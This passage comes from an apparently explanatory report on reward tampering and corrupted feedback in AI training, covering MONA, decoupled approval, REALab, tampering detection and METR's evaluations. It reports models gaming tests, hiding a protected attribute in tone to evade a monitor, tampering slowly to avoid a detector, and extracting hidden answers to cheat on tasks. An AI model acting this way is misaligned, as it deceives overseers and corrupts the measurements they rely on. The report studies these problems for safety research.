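In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the tests with the reward that the program earns later, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but trained each step only on that step's reward. The resulting model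 earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected how it learned.

In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one case, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

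Although the model seemed to be evading a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, the monitor had little effect on the result. The researchers once accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality in its tone.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a plan before seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned, because the frozen copy also responded to tone. Unlike MONA, *RLHS* collects ratings after people have seen simulated consequences. This exposes advice that pleases people at first and disappoints them later, but it also lets an agent earn approval through outcomes that its overseer doesn't understand.

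Judging in advance also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves initially looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA doesn't prevent one-step cheating, such as hard-coding the answers to the tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time didn't need MONA and recommended improving monitoring first.

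A designer can choose a horizon between one step and the long term. Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid in which an agent can block a camera and push extra blocks into a hole. An agent trained one step at a time did the task as intended, while one with a long horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some intermediate horizons it still did so without cheating.

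### Asking about one action while taking another

A short-sighted agent can still tamper if the tampering action immediately raises its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the policy choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other. Training then uses the supervisor's answer to adjust only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

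Suppose the supervisor gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks about the action it takes, tampering earns 10 and work earns 1. With decoupling, let p be the probability that the policy tampers. The average score is then 1 + 10p when the agent asks about work and 10p when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages equally, so the average for work is always 1 higher.

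The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Suppose instead that tampering leads the supervisor to approve of it, and so adds 10 only to the scores of questions about tampering. These questions still receive 10p on average, where p is the probability of tampering, but questions about work now receive 1. Training therefore reinforces tampering once p exceeds 10 per cent, while tampering dies out if p is below that threshold. The method also requires a supervisor who can accurately judge an action's long-term consequences.

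Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks stores the agent's score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, it earns 1 point for each small apple it collects and 10 for a large apple behind a locked door.

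| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with short-sighted approval. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent of episodes.

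The detector had caught all tampering by an agent that wasn't in its training data. But when the researchers used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval avoids this problem because it doesn't need to recognise tampering.

These results come from favourable conditions. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was far better informed than a person would usually be. Moving a block also shifts the stored score by roughly the same amount whatever the agent has asked, the kind of tampering the proof covers. A person who has changed their mind about one subject is harder to model this way.

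### How selection can restore a long horizon

An agent trained on immediate reward won't necessarily behave short-sightedly. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes its own future data. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks could become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

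They showed this with an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating subtracts 0.5 points now and adds 1 point at the next step, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0.5 points more per step than one that never does. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and under an ordinary algorithm it almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The algorithm copied agents that had already been cooperating because they were receiving the benefits when it compared performance. Cooperation is harmless here, but the same selection could favour a recommender that had made its users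 more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues also found long-sighted behaviour without a population. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs the agent still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent tended to repeat its previous action, so it usually cooperated when it was already benefiting from earlier cooperation, and the algorithm credited the new action with that benefit.

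In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only when recommenders were more than 60 per cent accurate. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that users could change in these ways, so the result is evidence that population-based training can amplify such changes, but it doesn't show that this happens on real platforms.

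As a remedy, they rotated the agents among copies of the environment, so that if one agent invested in the future, another would benefit. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A company can apply the same kind of selection without a special algorithm. If it trains several models on users' immediate reactions and keeps the one with the most returning users after a month, it selects for anything that keeps people coming back, including changes to the users themselves. Training only on immediate reactions does not prevent this, because the selection happens outside the training run.

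### When foresight corrects errors and when it pays for manipulation

The case for foresight starts from the steering term, which adjusts an answer's reward to account for the answer's effect on the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues tested the term only with labels that the policy couldn't influence. Claims about what happens when the policy can influence the labels are inferred from their formula.

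Let r be an answer's present score, L the label it would receive in retraining, and w the strength of the steering correction. In the simplified version for direct ratings, the score with foresight is

r + w(L − r).

If L equals the answer's true quality U, this corrects the reward model's error. But if the answer also sways its raters and raises its own label by m, then L = U + m and the score becomes

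r + w(U − r) + wm.

The last term rewards the policy for misleading its raters. Gauthier and colleagues' general formula likewise rewards answers that push the reward model towards overestimating them.

Suppose, for example, that retraining moves each score halfway to its label and w is 0.5. The score with foresight is then the score the answer would have after retraining. Only the persuasive answer can sway its raters.

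| Answer | True quality | Present score | Next label | Score with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Overrated | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Persuasive | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

If only the plain and overrated answers are available, a short-sighted policy picks the overrated one and a far-sighted policy picks the plain one, which is better. If the persuasive answer is also available, the far-sighted policy picks that instead, because the same calculation that corrected the reward model's error now rewards the policy for creating a new error.

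A short-sighted policy has no incentive to look for the persuasive answer, but could still find it by chance. One round of retraining on that answer would raise its score from 4 to 6.5, the highest of the three, and the short-sighted policy would then choose it too. By contrast, the overrated answer's score would fall below the plain answer's after two rounds of accurate labels. Making a policy indifferent to its effect on the labels may therefore delay manipulation, but it can't keep the labels accurate.

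Protecting the labels helps whether or not the optimiser has foresight. If more than 40 per cent of the persuasive answer's label came from raters it couldn't sway, the label would fall below 7, and an optimiser with foresight would choose the plain answer. These raters are an outside reference. The share needed depends on how strongly the answer sways the other raters.

Gauthier and colleagues' lookahead method can't distinguish earlier underrating from successful persuasion. It treats a rise in an answer's score after retraining as a sign that the answer was underrated, but persuasion would produce the same rise.

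Foresight is therefore useful when the policy can affect which answers people label but not how they label them. If the policy can also affect how people label answers, as a chatbot trained on its users' ratings can, indifference is safer, though not sufficient.

### Planning for a correction without steering it

An agent can also anticipate corrections without having an incentive to change them. In a design that Everitt and colleagues call counterfactual reward, the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that reward. In the grid, the harmless policy might walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward to favour diamonds, so it delivers the diamond. Its actual behaviour can't change what it is trying to predict, because that depends only on what would have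 happened under the harmless policy.

This requires the agent to learn how users make corrections and to predict events that never happen, which can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the harmless policy, such as a user's objection to a danger the agent created.

An alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. If the agent considers the user trustworthy, it visits them as soon as possible to learn more. Its designers have to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction or believe corrupted feedback. Both designs give the agent a reason to seek information about the user's wishes, and neither rules out obtaining it by force.

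### Which preferences should count when people change?

These designs work best if the user has settled preferences for the agent to discover. Kumar and colleagues consider a personal assistant that could raise its ratings by making its user dependent on addictive games. They judge the assistant by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". This standard gives a clear answer for addictive games, but a less clear one when people change in ways they are glad of.

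Suppose someone rates their usual evenings at 6 out of 10 and a new activity at 3, but would rate the new activity at 9 after a year of it. The assistant probably shouldn't encourage the activity if it is gambling, but encouragement might be welcome if it is playing the piano. The ratings are identical, so no rule that uses only the ratings can recommend the piano and reject gambling.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight ways to define what an AI system should do when people's preferences change and the system can influence the change. They find that each definition either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The difficulties are easiest to see in the main options:

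- **Earlier preferences.** The assistant would reject gambling, but it would reject the piano too. It would also hold people to views they had since abandoned for good reasons.
- **Later preferences.** It would encourage both activities. This option gives the assistant a motive to turn people into whoever is easiest to please.
- **Present preferences, without planning for change.** The assistant would offer the usual evenings and have no reason to promote either activity. It could still change people by accident and then serve the changed preferences. The Oracle in Jiang and colleagues' simulation always showed users what they currently liked best, and their interests still narrowed.
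- **The preferences people would have had without the system.** It could support the piano for someone who would have come to love it anyway. But nobody can observe that alternative life, in which advertisers or friends might have been just as manipulative.
- **Only what earlier and later preferences both support.** The person rates the new activity below their usual evenings at the start and above them a year later, so the assistant could encourage neither gambling nor the piano. It would rarely help anyone make a major change.

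Krueger and colleagues would rather a system have no incentive to change people's preferences than have an incentive to preserve them, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change people's minds. This doesn't settle what the system should do about changes it causes unintentionally.

More information about the person could help distinguish the two activities. Many people would say in advance that they would like to become a keen pianist and would hate to become a keen gambler. An assistant could use these views as well as the ratings. However, it could also influence the views, so someone would need to record them before it could do so. People also can't always foresee which changes they will later value.

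## Can the damage be detected and repaired from inside the loop?

Those designs are meant to prevent damage. Once damage may have happened, someone has to decide whether the signal is still reliable. The most readily available evidence is the signal itself, which generally isn't enough. An optimiser can do better if some of its information comes from sources the damage hasn't affected, or if it optimises less hard.

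### Two worlds with the same rewards

The clearest account of this limit came four years before the rocks-and-diamonds work, when Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separated the reward an agent sees from the reward it ought to see. Each state s of the environment has a true reward T(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never observes. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward

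O(s) = C_s(T(s)).

The subscript means the corruption can differ from state to state. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor and make it read 1. Random noise would average out over many visits, but the sensor gives the same wrong reading every time the robot is in the shower.

Suppose the robot has observed a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 for baking cakes. In one world the sensor works, so the true reward is 1 for showering and 0 for baking. In another the sensor reverses every reward, so the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, its average true reward per step is x in the first world and 1 − x in the second. It can guarantee at most one-half per step, by splitting its time equally.

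The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world, where the true reward in state s is T(s), with one where it is 1 − T(s) and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. An agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can only do better in one by doing equally worse in the other.

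Ruling out a sensor that reverses everything, which is far-fetched anyway, doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that knows at most two states are corrupt and that high true rewards are common. The agent treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one. In the worst case, it still settles permanently on the worst available state, which looks good, while the best state looks the worst. With 100 states that could be corrupt, it loses 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

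### Learning about one state from another

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reading. Suppose there are two states, every reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 (if the second state is corrupt) or both be 1 (if the first is).

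Suppose the agent can learn both rewards from either state, and gets the answer "0 and 1" in both. That answer could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so it must be right. Similarly, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Decoupled approval also relies on separating where an agent is from what it asks about.

More generally, suppose at most q states corrupt the information an agent receives while in them. The agent can then work out a state's true reward by observing that state from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states of any kind. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of them give the correct reward.

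This vote assumes that errors depend on where the agent is. The observers' independence matters more than their number, because seven people who share a mistaken belief about showers would give the same wrong answer in every room.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without a second source of information can still limit its losses by optimising less hard. In quantilisation, a method that Everitt and colleagues adapt from Taylor, the agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of picking the state with the highest. This will usually avoid corrupt states if they are rare, whereas a maximiser seeks them out because they have the highest observed rewards.

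Let c be the largest possible share of corrupt states. With a threshold of 1 − √c, the average loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √c)².

If at most 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. The proof assumes that high rewards are common, which here means at least 316 states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt one is therefore at most 3.2 per cent, and the average loss is at most about 0.06. A maximiser could lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

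The guarantee weakens as corruption spreads, with a maximum loss of 0.19 if 1 per cent of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10 per cent are. In a self-reinforcing loop, a threshold that was cautious enough at the start may therefore offer little protection later. Choosing actions at random also doesn't replace choosing a destination at random, because an agent that acts at random will usually end up in a corrupt state if most actions lead to it.

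The simple version also requires an agent that can stay anywhere. Everitt and colleagues describe a general version, but it has to estimate the value of every possible policy, and they consider it impractical.

### Looking for traces of tampering

Real systems often have several measurements of the same outcome, and someone who fakes one may forget another. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could learn to spot cases in which every measurement indicated success but the outcome was a failure. They built four data sets, each with a trusted part, where the measurements were always right, and an untrusted part, which included some of these cases. The detectors learned from the texts and the measurements, without access to the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

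In one data set, short programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a vault. Three sensors measure the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one fake success, the thief replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code has already fixed the shine reading and the printed contents. In another data set, the measurements are tests of a program. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

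One of the better methods used failed tampering to help detect successful tampering. If two measurements indicate success and a third doesn't, something has probably interfered. The method trained a detector to recognise such cases from the model's internal representation of the text, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed.

Four methods clearly beat the simple alternatives on the diamond data. On stories about an AI system that might deceive its auditors, the best method helped but was far from perfect. No method made much progress on the faulty programs. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' difficulty predicting the test results, and note that the program data contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence. These results are discouraging because the diamond data were the least realistic of the four data sets, and the programs came closest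 to a problem developers face.

Later results are also uneven. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors of unusual activity inside a model. A detector's score is how often it ranked an abnormal case above a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score on arithmetic was between 0.86 and 0.93. On questions about population, it was 0.91 for a model from Mistral and 0.49 for one from Meta, so a detector that works on one model may fail on another.

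In the 2023 tests, researchers wrote the tampering into fixed data, so no agent was learning to avoid detection. The agents in REALab learned to avoid detection once training penalised them for being caught. A detector is therefore safer to use as a check than as part of the reward.

### When the result depends on how the model behaved

METR (2026) ran into a practical version of the problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

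| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first rule treats a model that cheated on a task as unable to do it honestly, which may be too harsh. The last rule treats an answer obtained by cheating as evidence of skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. It had few such tasks to begin with, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more.

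METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so they were only partly an outside reference.

Less visible cheating would not necessarily make such measurements easier to trust. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety similarly warns that training may inadvertently teach models to hide from monitors.

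UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8 per cent of tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent of tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 0.8 per cent could mean that the model rarely cheats and the testers catch it every time, or that it cheats in 20 per cent of tests and they catch one case in 25. The report gives no reason to believe the second explanation, but the rate alone can't rule it out. A high rate is easier to interpret, because any undetected cheating would only make the true rate higher.

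### Warning signs before a loop runs away

A loop may show some warning signs before it crosses a threshold. In the linear model, the loop gain is also the share of a small disturbance that remains after one round. Disturbances therefore take longer to fade as the gain approaches 1, which is called critical slowing down.

The curved model from earlier shows why this can be more informative than the size of the error. When the fresh error per round is 0.02, the gain at the healthy equilibrium is about 0.45, and a small disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in about three rounds. At 0.028, just before the healthy equilibrium disappears, the gain is 0.81 and the same recovery takes about 11 rounds. Between these two points, the error itself rises only from about 0.03 to 0.05.

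Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, looked for this effect in drones with damaged propellers. Their main drone consistently lost control when about 30 per cent of a blade was missing, and occasionally at 15 per cent, but still flew almost normally at 10 per cent. Over 247 flights, they measured how similar each reading of rotor speed was to the one before. This similarity should increase as recovery slows. It was higher with 15 per cent damage than with none in 76 per cent of comparisons. With 10 per cent damage, it was higher in 59 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. The method therefore detected a shift before the flying looked wrong, though a single measurement of similarity would be a weak warning.

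The indicator doesn't show how close the threshold is or what is causing the problem, and it needs a record of healthy behaviour for comparison. Applying it to the loops in this report would be harder. A drone produces a stream of readings in a single flight, while the experiments on iterated RLHF ran for only four or five rounds. The monitor must also track the error, which can't be measured without an outside reference. For example, if viewers copy a service's predictions, their ratings may look steady.

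Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict a proxy's breaking point. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, and limited data, computing power and model capacity mean that training doesn't fully achieve even what they specify. Some of the resulting gaps are harmless under strong optimisation and others make the true outcome worse and worse, but developers can't tell which kind they have without a mathematical description of the gap. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

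The argument is convincing about what can be learned from a proxy alone, but weaker as a claim about all forecasting. Gao and colleagues did predict how true quality would change under much stronger selection. They could do this because they had a separate measure of true quality and could repeat the experiment. The argument also creates a problem for its own remedy, because without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can be sure that a chosen limit comes before it.

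### Keeping the yardstick out of reach

The practical response is to check progress against a measure that the optimiser can neither alter nor train on. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) gives the example of a self-improving agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model examines the agent's mistakes on one set of questions and writes a repair, such as a new instruction for reading the evidence. Automatic checks limit which parts of the agent the repair can change. The system keeps the repair only if it also does no harm on a held-out set of questions.

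In one run, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the questions used to develop the repairs but by only 4 on the held-out questions. Testing on the development questions alone would have greatly overstated the improvement. Across five random splits of the questions, held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points in four and by 1 point in the fifth.

In that fifth case the gate accepted repairs whose gains were no larger than chance would produce, because it required only that held-out accuracy not fall. A worthless repair that changes 20 answers, each equally likely to get better or worse, would pass such a gate 59 per cent of the time. If the gate required that at least six more answers get better than get worse, the repair would pass only 13 per cent of the time, but some repairs with small real gains would fail too.

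Even held-out questions become a less reliable test with repeated use. Each time the system keeps a repair because of its results on them, it selects slightly for whatever suits those particular questions. Nakajima's reported gains appear to come from the same questions the gate used, so they may be a little high. A third set of questions, used once at the end, would avoid this.

### What repair takes

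Blocking the optimiser's access protects future measurements but does not repair old records. If true and corrupted entries look alike, nobody can tell which to delete unless someone recorded the optimiser's influence at the time, as police patrol logs do. Without such a record, someone has to measure again, which may be impossible if the original people or conditions are gone.

Repair without outside labels can work if the data still contain correct exceptions to the misleading pattern. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A model trained on these pictures relies too heavily on the background. When Kumar altered the pictures slightly, the model's answers changed far more often for the exceptions, so they could be identified. Giving them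 more weight in training raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the exceptions were labelled in advance. If every bird had appeared against its usual background, the method would have had no exceptions to find.

In other cases repair needs an outside reference, and detecting small amounts of damage takes many checks. Suppose a signal is normally right 90 per cent of the time. An operator who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 85 per cent, by the usual statistical standard, would need nearly 700 independently checked cases from before the fall and as many from after it. Detecting a fall to 89 per cent would take nearly 15,000 of each. If tampering affects one case in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example.

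Each check also requires more human time as systems take on longer work. One person attempting each of METR's 31 long tasks once would need at least 248 hours, and a single 270-hour task would occupy someone for nearly seven working weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which would reduce the work of building tests if it worked, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful.
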